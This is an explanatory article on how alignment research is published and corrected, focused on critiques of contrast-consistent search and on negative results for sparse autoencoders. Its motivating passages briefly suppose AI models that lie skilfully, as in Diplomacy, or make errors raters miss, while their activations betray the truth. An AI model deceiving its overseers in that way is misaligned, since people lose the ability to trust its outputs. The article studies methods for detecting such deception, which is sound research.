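# Public Retractions and Negative-Result Updates by Alignment Researchers

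## What counts as a correction, and where alignment research is published

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Its researchers work at universities, at nonprofit institutes and at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They publish much of their work as preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), on laboratory websites, and on two internet forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A claim can therefore influence what other people work on before any independent referee has reviewed it. Some of these claims turn out to be wrong or too strong. Formal retractions are very rare in the field, so corrections usually take other forms, and the form affects what a reader should conclude.

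### Five kinds of public revision

In a hypothetical case, a team reports that it can tell true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy by looking inside a language model. Five quite different things could happen next.

The most drastic correction is a retraction, a formal notice from a journal, a conference or the authors that readers should no longer rely on the work. A notice might read, "The journal retracts the paper because a contractor made up the labels." The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, reserves retraction for articles so seriously flawed that their findings "cannot be relied upon", as quoted in *Amending the Scientific Record* by the publisher MDPI. Journals can also issue a milder notice, the expression of concern. COPE recommends one when an editor finds doubts about a paper credible but the inquiry will take months, according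 to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

A correction, in the broad sense, is any public statement that an earlier claim was wrong, overstated or unsupported. A self-correction is one made by the original authors. It repairs or weakens a claim and leaves the rest of the work intact, for example, "We found that test statements had leaked into our training data; the accuracy is 81%, not 95%." Other researchers can also weaken a claim by publishing a refutation, for example, "A second group reaches 94% by counting the word 'not', without looking inside the model."

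A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what people hoped, or did no better than a simpler one. For example, a team might test a lie detector on a sales chatbot and find that it catches no more lies than guessing would. Nobody had promised that it would work on sales chatbots, so there may be no earlier claim to correct. An update is a public change in someone's confidence or plans, such as a team announcing that it will stop working on lie detection and study training data instead. A change of priorities like this can leave every published number intact. It may follow from a failure, but people also change direction because they have found something more promising.

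Announcements often combine several kinds of update. In one forum post, researchers can report a negative result, admit that they oversold a method in an earlier paper, and announce a new research direction. A reader in a hurry may think they have retracted everything.

### Where the work appears

For each venue, it helps to know who checks a claim before publication, whether the text can change afterward, whether the old wording remains available, and where corrections appear.

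Many alignment papers first appear on arXiv, a free online repository of preprints. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is scholarly and in the right subject area, but they do not referee it. Authors can later post a replacement, which gets a new version number and is shown by default. The old versions remain available, and according to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, each public version is a permanent part of the scientific record. An author who finds a mistake can fix it in the text or append an erratum, and anyone can compare the versions.

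Authors can also withdraw a paper. *Withdrawing an article* requires them to give a reason, which arXiv displays publicly. The current version then has no text to download, but earlier versions remain available in full, under a banner about the withdrawal. Some withdrawals are retractions. But authors who merge two short papers into a longer one also withdraw the leftover paper, with a note pointing to the merged text, so the stated reason is better evidence of a retraction than the word "withdrawn". Critics have to post a paper of their own. arXiv gives a "Comment" on someone else's paper its own identifier and does the same for the authors' reply. If the argument continues, each side has to revise its existing document.

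Machine-learning researchers treat conferences as their main refereed venues, as most sciences treat journals. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, anonymous referees read anonymized submissions and the authors reply in writing. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews and discussion for every paper it accepts, so later readers can see which weaknesses the referees spotted. Authors can post a preprint under their own names beforehand, so other people may read a paper before the referees do. After acceptance, authors can make only minor changes, and only for a short period after the conference. NeurIPS accepts submissions under the heading "Negative Results" but expects the bar for them to be high. It can also revoke a paper's published status for breaches of its ethics code, but that penalty is meant for misconduct and is of little use to someone who has made an honest mistake.

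How an error is corrected after publication depends on who hosts the paper. The Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series that includes ICML's papers, lets anyone with a GitHub account propose a fix to an obvious typo in a paper's listing. To change the paper itself, according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an author needs permission from the volume's editor, and GitHub keeps a record of the change. The ACL Anthology, the archive of computational linguistics, processes revisions, errata and retractions, according to its help page *Requesting Corrections*. By contrast, a 2020 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections*, quotes a reply from the IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many conference proceedings, saying that its proceedings are a "snapshot" of what attendees received, with "no mechanism for publishing corrections".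 Authors who discovered an error were free to correct it in a later publication. Outsiders who find an error usually have to write a new paper too, which is one reason some researchers have proposed a conference track for refutations.

Laboratories publish on their own websites, where the only check before publication is whatever they arrange among their own staff. They also control the page afterward, and can add a dated note, rewrite a paragraph or do nothing. A reader who wants the earlier wording depends on the laboratory's record of changes or an outside web archive. Outside critics have to publish elsewhere, where readers of the original may not see the criticism.

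Some laboratory teams make up for the lack of peer review by telling readers how far to trust a piece. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, post short notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. They open the June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) by asking readers to "treat these results like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments" at a lab meeting, and not like a mature paper. They add that some of the notes are minor points they are unlikely ever to write up. The site has long carried such warnings. *Transformer Circuit Videos* came with a warning that "errors are very possible" and a note that later papers had superseded the first few recordings.

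Google DeepMind's interpretability team borrowed the lab-meeting comparison for its own progress update and added a slightly stronger caveat: "We expect to be wrong about at least some of the things in here!" The update included replications and negative results that might never have appeared in a paper. One of them corrected an informal January update from Anthropic's researchers. The team retried the training technique proposed there, found that it did worse than the older method, and then modified it until it was competitive.

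Such notices make a later reversal less significant, because a researcher who abandons a remark made at a lab meeting has given up much less than one who abandons the headline result of a finished paper. But the notice sits at the top of the page, so a reader who finds the result through a citation or a social media post doesn't see it.

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning, with a large readership interested in AI. Its team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 as a more selective site for researchers, and the two share a database. According to the site's FAQ, titled *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, and members post without review. Anyone else's submission goes into a queue for a decision within three days. AI Alignment Forum's *This is how submissions work for non-members* explains that the post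 is live on LessWrong during that time, where everyone can discuss it and its author can edit it. On LessWrong itself, moderators vet newcomers, while approved users' posts go up without further human review. The site's administrators announced in *New LessWrong editor, also an update to our LLM policy* that an automatic filter would reject even approved users' posts if they looked machine-written, but the filter does not check whether posts are accurate.

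The scrutiny comes after publication, from comments and votes. The founders of the Alignment Forum described its distributed rating of quality as a form of "peer review". The result of the voting is a forum score, or "karma", a total in which the votes of well-regarded users weigh more. It's a loose sense of peer review, because LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and a post can earn that by being interesting. (LessWrong also holds an annual review of older posts.)

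On a forum, a critic can reply directly below a post and the author can change the text the same day, but the old wording is harder to recover. In an undated exchange, *How to see the last update date of a post*, a respondent who appears to be on the site's staff explained that readers could not see the version history of a normal post, although administrators could make those versions visible by marking a "major revision". When readers cannot see earlier versions, an unannounced edit can remove both an error and the evidence of it. *New versions of posts in "Map and Territory"* describes a fuller system that the developers had built for a few book-length texts. It sorted changes into major, minor and trivial ones and marked old comments as outdated after a major change, and the developers planned to extend it to everyone. The site may have changed since either post.

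### Activations, probes, baselines and out-of-distribution tests

Several of the disputed claims concern attempts to read information out of a neural network. A language model turns each word or word fragment in a sentence into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and transforms these lists through many layers. These numbers are called the model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from them.

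Suppose researchers write 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Peru"). They run each one through the model and record the activations $x$ at the last word. The probe multiplies every number in $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

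Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. The researchers use 800 labeled statements to adjust both until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Then they test the probe on the other 200, and it gets 95% right.

Whether the probe's accuracy is impressive depends on the baseline, the simpler method it must beat to show that it adds something. Coin-flipping gets 50%, which is easy to beat. A stronger baseline is to ask the model whether each statement is true. If asking gets 94%, the probe's advantage is two statements out of 200, which could easily be luck.

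An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ in kind from the training data. The researchers might test the probe on statements about chemistry, and if accuracy drops to 55%, the probe has probably learned something about cities. Negated sentences are a sharper test, because a probe that had learned only which cities and countries belong together would label "Paris is not in Peru" false and get nearly every sentence of that type wrong.

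Passing both tests doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner compared two internal components that both respond to the word "green". When they asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing one component changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking components and had a second model rank the members of each group by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and blind guessing averages 0.5, the second model scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activated each component most strongly. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was given information about which later components each one feeds into. Ten groups is a small sample, and the lab-meeting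 notice applies to this result too, but the grass example shows that a component can respond to a concept without affecting the answer.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof or a counterexample applies to general claims. Suppose someone argues that any probe meeting a certain condition must have found what the model believes. A single probe that meets the condition but tracks something else refutes the argument. Only experiments can show whether the method still often works in practice.

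Comparing a method with a baseline addresses the more practical question of whether the method is worth using on the tasks tested. Doing worse than the baseline weakens the case for using the method but provides little evidence about other kinds of tasks. The method could still be a good tool for exploring a network even if it is a poor classifier.

When researchers re-examine an old observation, they often keep the data but change the interpretation. They may find that the original examples were unrepresentative, or that a puzzling pattern disappears when measured differently. Either finding can remove the support for a conclusion without showing that the opposite is true.

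Authors' accounts of their failed work include details no outsider could supply, such as which experiments they left out and what they privately doubted at the time. But authors have a stake in how their work is judged, and they choose which failures to describe and how to explain them.

Revised measurements and forecasts need the most careful labeling. A revision is a correction if it exposes a mistake in the old figure, and an update if it simply rests on more data, in which case the first estimate may have been reasonable at the time.

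Two further questions about the record as a whole are how much attention corrections get compared with the claims they correct, and whether publishing without peer review makes researchers more or less willing to correct themselves.

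## Proofs and counterexamples against unsupervised knowledge probing

Researchers need statements already labeled true or false to train a linear probe for truth. They can easily label a statement about the location of Paris, but they cannot label answers to questions that nobody can answer yet, which are the questions where people would most like an independent check on a model's answers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. Within about a year, other researchers had used experiments and a three-line proof to refute the main argument for why CCS works. This removed much of the reason to expect it to work where labels don't exist. Nobody retracted the paper, and the critics also got high accuracies when they ran the method much as its authors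 had.

### The case for probing without labels

In this literature, a model's "knowledge" means the information about the world stored in its weights. A model can output falsehoods despite this information, and Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which training could cause this. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, because people write them down. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't spot. Larger models would not solve either problem, since the training objective causes both. But a representation of truth is useful for many tasks, so the activations may still contain one. Burns and colleagues imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. Such agents might lie very well while their activations still differed between lies and honest statements.

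Vikrant Varma of Google DeepMind, who became one of the method's critics, gave a related reason in a talk (Varma 2024, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*). Varma pointed out that measuring how well a system performs a task is easier than finding out why it acts as it does, so labels are missing in the cases where the risk is highest.

### How contrast-consistent search works

The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. Suppose researchers have several hundred yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", but not the answers.

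The researchers first write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and exactly one of them is true. The researchers then run both texts through the model and record the activations at the end of each.

One text in each pair ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so a probe trained on these activations could learn just to detect the ending. To prevent this, the researchers normalize the two groups separately. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and divide by the group's standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" group. This gives both groups the same average. They hope the main difference left within each pair is that one text is true and the other false.

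A linear probe then turns the two activations into two probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$. With no labels to match, the researchers adjust the probe's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe that returned 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes uncertain answers. It is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero.

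| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A probe that always returns the same number $p$ has a loss of $(2p-1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$. This is smallest at $p = 0.4$, where it equals 0.2. A probe can therefore reach 0.2 without learning anything, and one that has found something resembling truth ought to have a lower loss.

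To answer a question, the researchers average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ and take anything above 0.5 as "Yes". But a probe that gets every question right and one that gets every question wrong both have a loss of zero, so the researchers can't use the loss to tell them apart. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the probe's answers and of the same answers reversed, then reported the higher figure. Scored this way, no probe can fall below 50%, and even a random one will usually score above it. They also sketched a way to choose between the two sets of answers without labels.

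### What the authors claimed

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including movie reviews, topic classification and commonsense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias toward one answer. On one of the models, RoBERTa, CCS did two points worse than asking. A probe trained with labels, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive than asking to the wording of the prompt.

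Another experiment, closer to the motivating problem, started the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to push the model toward more wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect. This weakens the result, because the unusual prompt may have confused the model whether or not the answers in it were false.

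The 4-point gain was modest, but the explanation for it excited people. The authors argued that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a language model are likely to share, so a probe with that structure has probably found truth. They called their investigation of what CCS finds preliminary and said they had not tried the method on models that were actively lying. In a forum post published around the same time, Burns suggested that a model would have only a few "truth-like" features. If so, people could list them and work out which one represented the model's beliefs.

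### Roger's tests and the authors' reply

Fabien Roger tested these ideas in a March 2023 forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger found the research direction promising but thought people had "got a bit carried away" with the results. The tests used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, two of the original six models, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

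Some of the results favored CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so the method was not just exploiting a different quirk in every dataset. On datasets where CCS was accurate, it also found roughly the same direction each time Roger restarted it.

Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Comparing CCS with a coin flip had therefore made it look better than it was.

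Roger also tested whether the probe was unique. After CCS had found one direction in the activations, Roger ran it again, constraining the new direction to be orthogonal to the first, and repeated this until there were 20 directions. Accuracy barely fell. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger estimated that identifying the right one would take at least 20 bits of further information, whereas Burns had hoped that a small number would be enough.

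Perhaps the most awkward finding was that the loss on questions held back from training was sometimes higher than 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that always returns 0.4. The probes had overfitted, and often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. They still tended to lean further toward the right answer than the wrong one, which kept the accuracy high. Readers of the original paper could not have seen this, because its first figure showed the training data but wasn't marked as such.

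On GPT-J, the CCS probe on the last layer also became much less accurate when Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, while a probe trained with labels did not. Probing an earlier layer helped. The code that Burns and colleagues released also had bugs. An unsigned list, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, includes a missing step in the linear probe and normalization before the data were split into training and test sets. Roger used a modified version of the code.

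One of the paper's authors replied in the comments and agreed with most of the post. The author accepted that future work should use random probes as a baseline, that nobody yet knew whether the feature CCS found corresponded to a model's "beliefs", and that the figure should have been labeled as training data. The authors had already made this small correction to the label in the conference version and promised to make it in the preprint.

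The author disputed three points. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate to a fifth, which the author considered a large difference. In the author's view, the mismatch between training and test data mattered less for a method without labels, because users could add new questions to the training set. The author also argued that the 20 directions might be 20 versions of the same thing.

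Orthogonal probes can all draw the same distinction. If the activations of all true statements sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and those of all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate would be a perfect classifier and orthogonal to the others, yet they would all classify every statement the same way. One of Roger's own results is consistent with this, since accuracy dropped to chance when Roger removed the single direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. The 20 probes show that CCS doesn't single out one direction, but they would have to give different answers to show that it could have found 20 different things.

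The defense of the training data is weaker. If a probe can reach a low loss by overfitting its training questions, a low loss is poor evidence that it tracks truth, no matter how many new questions its users add.

### Simpler methods on the same pairs

The original paper also gave reason to doubt that the loss mattered much. Burns and colleagues had tried simpler methods on the same contrast pairs. For each question, they subtracted the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Classifying by that direction gave 69.2% accuracy, only two points below CCS. A related method, which finds a direction along which the data form two separate clusters, gave 69.8%.

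The CCS paper presented this result as good news, since it suggested that truth is a prominent feature and easy to find. But the result also suggests that CCS gets most of its accuracy from the contrast pairs and little from the consistency requirement. Later experiments at Google DeepMind supported this second interpretation. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, k-means did about as well as CCS and varied far less from run to run, although it only sorts the differences into two clusters.

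A little algebra makes the similarity less surprising. Let $a$ and $b$ be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. After normalization both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

$$\text{Var}(a - b) = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab]$$

where $E$ denotes an average over all the questions. PCA picks the direction that makes this as large as possible. The first two terms are large when the positions are extreme, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors nearly the same property as the CCS loss, without anyone having built in an idea about truth.

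### A zero-loss probe for any yes-no rule

In December 2023, a Google DeepMind team that had hoped to use CCS to detect deception published a stronger criticism, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023). The team proved that every possible way of sorting questions into yes and no satisfies the CCS loss perfectly, which contradicts the argument for CCS that few features other than truth would satisfy it.

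Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Then:

1. Let the probe return $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$.
2. The first term of the loss is $(h + 1 - h - 1)^2 = 0$.
3. Either $h$ or $1 - h$ is zero, so the second term is zero too.

For example, the rule might be "answer yes if the question has an even number of letters". "Do fish have gills?" has 15 letters, so the probe returns $p^+ = 0$ and $p^- = 1$. This answer is wrong, but the probabilities are consistent and confident, so the probe's loss is zero, the same as that of a probe that answers every question correctly.

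The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. The proof replaces $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$ on any chosen set of questions. This only changes the sign of the quantity squared in the first term, so that term stays the same. The second term can change, because the original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The team considered this asymmetry unmotivated and used a symmetric version, $\min(p^+, p^-, 1-p^+, 1-p^-)^2$, which the replacement leaves unchanged. With this version, any probe can be turned into one that gives any set of answers at exactly the same loss.

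A defender of CCS could accept both theorems and still use the method. The theorems prove that certain probes exist, but CCS uses linear probes on a model's activations, and probably no linear probe can detect whether a question has an even number of letters. Even if one could, training might never find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. The restriction to linear probes may rule out little on the training data, since GPT-J's activations have 4,096 dimensions and a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit almost any labels. The restriction matters much more on new questions.

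The proof removes one reason for trusting CCS, the idea that its loss singles out truth. If CCS finds truth, it does so because truth happens to be the easiest feature for a linear probe to find in those activations with those prompts. Experiments are needed to tell whether truth is usually the easiest feature to find.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The team ran CCS, PCA and k-means on three of the original datasets and three models, changing only the text of the prompts. In the first experiment, they asked whether movie reviews were positive or negative and added a random word to the end of each prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

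On Chinchilla, all the methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to 50%. PCA and k-means instead sorted the texts by whether the extra word was "banana" or "shed". The CCS runs split into two groups, and in a substantial number of runs the probe detected the extra word with 100% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, whereas in the original CCS work Burns and colleagues ran the method 10 times and kept the run with the lowest loss. That difference could account for some of the spread, but choosing the run with the lowest loss is unlikely to fix the method, because a probe that detects "banana" can have a loss of zero.

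Appending "Banana" to data is artificial, so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews and added that "everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers". The team followed each review with a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from Alice. The probes learned to predict that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

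The paper cautions against treating this result as evidence that CCS can find a simulated character's beliefs in place of the model's own. Each text contained the word "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer, so a probe that only checked whether the two words matched would produce the same result.

The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a short text. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt gave a dislike of capitalism as the reason. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on all other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer on the company texts.

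A fourth experiment, with no added distraction, compared two prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, and the other described a careful professor who takes every question literally. The professor prompt made the probes on Chinchilla more accurate, as did the same instructions without the professor. This change shouldn't matter to a probe that detects what the model knows. Someone working without labels also couldn't tell which prompt was better.

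The effects were weaker on another language model, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to appear several times before the probes picked it up reliably, and the anti-capitalist version of Alice had little effect. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained information about the right answer, but the unsupervised methods found a more prominent feature instead.

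### The forum objection

When the team published a forum post about the paper, a commenter objected that the banana result should have been impossible. The same word appears in both halves of each contrast pair, so a probe that returned 1 whenever it detected "banana" would return 1 for both halves. Its loss would be 2 (last row of the table above), so by this argument training should not have produced it.

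The team answered that the probe had learned something more complicated. It returned 1 for the "positive" half of the pair and 0 for the "negative" half when a review ended in "banana", and the reverse when it ended in "shed". This is the construction in the proof, with banana as the rule $h$, and it has zero loss. Averaging the two outputs in the usual way shows whether the review ended in "banana".

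The probe has to detect an "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when the text ends in "banana" or its answer is "negative", but not both. A linear probe can't compute this from separate directions for "banana" and "negative". It can succeed only if the model's activations also contain a direction for the combination, and there was no obvious reason why they would. The commenter said it would be shocking if models had such directions in general.

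The team replied that plots they had left out of the paper did show such a direction, and that CCS depends on one even when it works as intended. Whether "this review is positive" is true depends on the combination of the review's sentiment and the answer. Normalization removes the direction for the answer alone but leaves the one for the combination, and the same happens when the answer is combined with the presence of the word "banana" instead of the review's sentiment.

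Sam Marks then tested the broader idea that models represent such combinations even for unrelated features. Marks set out to disprove it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), but found that it held in the cases tested, for reasons that remained unclear. Over about two weeks, a reasonable objection to the critique had led to evidence supporting it.

### How confident the critics were

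In their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues reported their confidence in their conclusions, based on a poll of five of the six authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for carrying out alignment strategies, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods that look for knowledge by checking consistency without labels.

The lower number makes sense because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss, and a future method could test for something more specific. The authors doubted the wider family of methods for a different reason. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of many different people, including political groups, famous individuals and the superstitious. Each set of beliefs would be consistent in much the same way as the model's own knowledge. The authors therefore doubted Burns's suggestion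 that there would be only a few candidates to check, but admitted they had no solid experimental evidence against it.

The researchers had built a set of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would recover those beliefs. The resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. The team listed several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and a wrong hypothesis. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of 90–95%, and one gave it 75%, but they said the failure had made them less confident. The paper does not mention this experiment, and the experiments it does report all support its thesis to some degree.

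The post also names three things that would substantially change the authors' minds:

- a demonstration that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others
- a loss whose logic gives a strong reason to expect the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

The last of these is the main disagreement with Burns and colleagues. The critics thought nobody had shown that CCS ever recovered the model's own knowledge, rather than that of a simulated person who usually agrees with the labels. One commenter doubted that models like Chinchilla have any knowledge of their own to recover, since they have learned only to continue human text and so, on this view, contain only simulated humans.

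### Repairs, a successor and new stress tests

Some researchers tried to fix CCS. The August 2023 post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* had pointed out another hidden dependence on labels. In all the original experiments, half of the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no", and nobody can guarantee that balance without knowing the answers. The method could fail when the answers were unbalanced.

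Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy for distractions like Alice in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Their method sorts the activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately, which removes a prominent distraction along with the "Yes" and "No" endings. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard type of equation with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy without a trial-and-error search. This version is tidier, but it doesn't make consistency any more specific to truth.

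Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, Roger and Marks, presented a more ambitious successor in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They accept the criticism, writing that CCS and similar methods often fail to find knowledge because many other prominent features are also logically consistent. Since Burns was the first author of the CCS paper, this is close to a self-correction, although it appears in an appendix to a paper about something else.

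Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with a model's predictions and doesn't use a probe. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that score highly on

$$U = \alpha P - I$$

Here $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from the other labeled examples, $I$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It then adds one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if $U$ goes up. The researchers can then train the model on the final labels.

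ICM performed far better than CCS. On TruthfulQA, it reached 90.9%, compared with 63.0% for CCS and 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On checking solutions to school math problems, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 67.0% and 78.1%. The comparison favored CCS by using its best layer and its better direction. Wen and colleagues write that they were very skeptical at first because the results looked too good to be true, so they deleted the correct labels from a copy of the data and ran the method again, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. ICM also outperformed human annotators at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, with about 80% accuracy compared with their 60%.

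They also built a task that the method could not solve. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then had the method pick the better of two poems without any information about this preference. It did no better than guessing. The method can bring out only concepts that are already prominent ("salient") in the model for the task.

This limit leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Labels recording Alice's opinions would be as easy to predict from one another as labels recording the truth, so mutual predictability favors the truth only where the truth is more prominent than Alice's opinions. High scores on standard benchmarks can't show how often that happens, because those benchmarks may not contain anything else as prominent as the truth.

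Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They argue that the usual datasets are too easy because nothing in them is more salient than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these features and ran CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and probes trained on easy labeled questions on them. In place of ICM, they used a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

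In one test, the methods had to classify public statements about politics by factual accuracy, but most sorted them by political leaning. In another, they had to spot malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or even 100% safe, roughly the data a company monitoring its own systems would have. A third test mixed math solutions with political value judgments to see whether the methods would be confident about the math and unsure about the politics.

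No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would track truth, and adding a small amount of supervision from easier questions. Both helped in some cases, but neither fixed the problem. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations, including those of methods much stronger than CCS, may have been too optimistic.

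## Sparse autoencoders compared with simple baselines

Contrast-consistent search looks only for truth in a model's activations. Many researchers wanted to find everything else represented there, also without labels, and from 2023 a popular tool for this was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second neural network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers lost confidence in SAEs because simpler methods repeatedly outperformed them on practical tasks, not because of any proof against them. Some of the people who reported these results had built and released SAEs themselves.

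### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE processes one activation at a time. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, an activation $x$ is a list of 3,584 numbers.

1. The SAE multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result, and sets every result below a threshold to zero. This produces a much longer list, $f$, with one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. Google DeepMind's public SAEs for this model have from about 16,000 to a million latents.
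2. Only a few latents stay above zero. In one of these SAEs, about 114 out of 131,000 are active on a typical word.
3. Each latent has its own direction, another list of 3,584 numbers. The SAE multiplies the direction of every active latent by that latent's strength and adds up the results. The sum, $\hat{x}$, is its reconstruction of the original activation.
4. During training, the researchers adjust all the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

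$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active latents multiplied by $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. A reconstruction that uses 100 latents and has an error of 0.2 gives a total loss of 1.2, while a rougher one that uses 40 latents and has an error of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.9, so training favors the rougher one. An SAE therefore discards some of the information in the activation to get a shorter description.

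The SAE learns its latents without labels for what they should mean. Afterward, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description, such as "mentions of living rooms".

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a pattern many researchers attributed to superposition. If each SAE latent matched one concept the model actually uses, a safety researcher could find the latent for "deception" and check whether it was active. Anthropic's undated information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* presents the method as a way to uncover how a model represents ideas such as friendship, screwdrivers and Paris. In October 2023, after a success on a small model, Anthropic wrote in *decomposing language models into understandable components* that the next main obstacle to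 interpreting large language models seemed, for the first time, to be "engineering rather than science".

It was hard to check whether an SAE had found a model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers instead compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents, and by how well written descriptions predicted when each latent would be active. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described how a useless SAE could do well on the second measure. Nearly all its latents would each respond to one pair of words, which is easy to describe, so the average score would be high even if the few remaining latents carried all the other information in a form nobody could read. The team recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active, which would expose the problem.

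This was a side note in a forum post titled *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The main part of the post reported how the team's SAEs performed on a downstream task, meaning a practical job outside interpretability itself.

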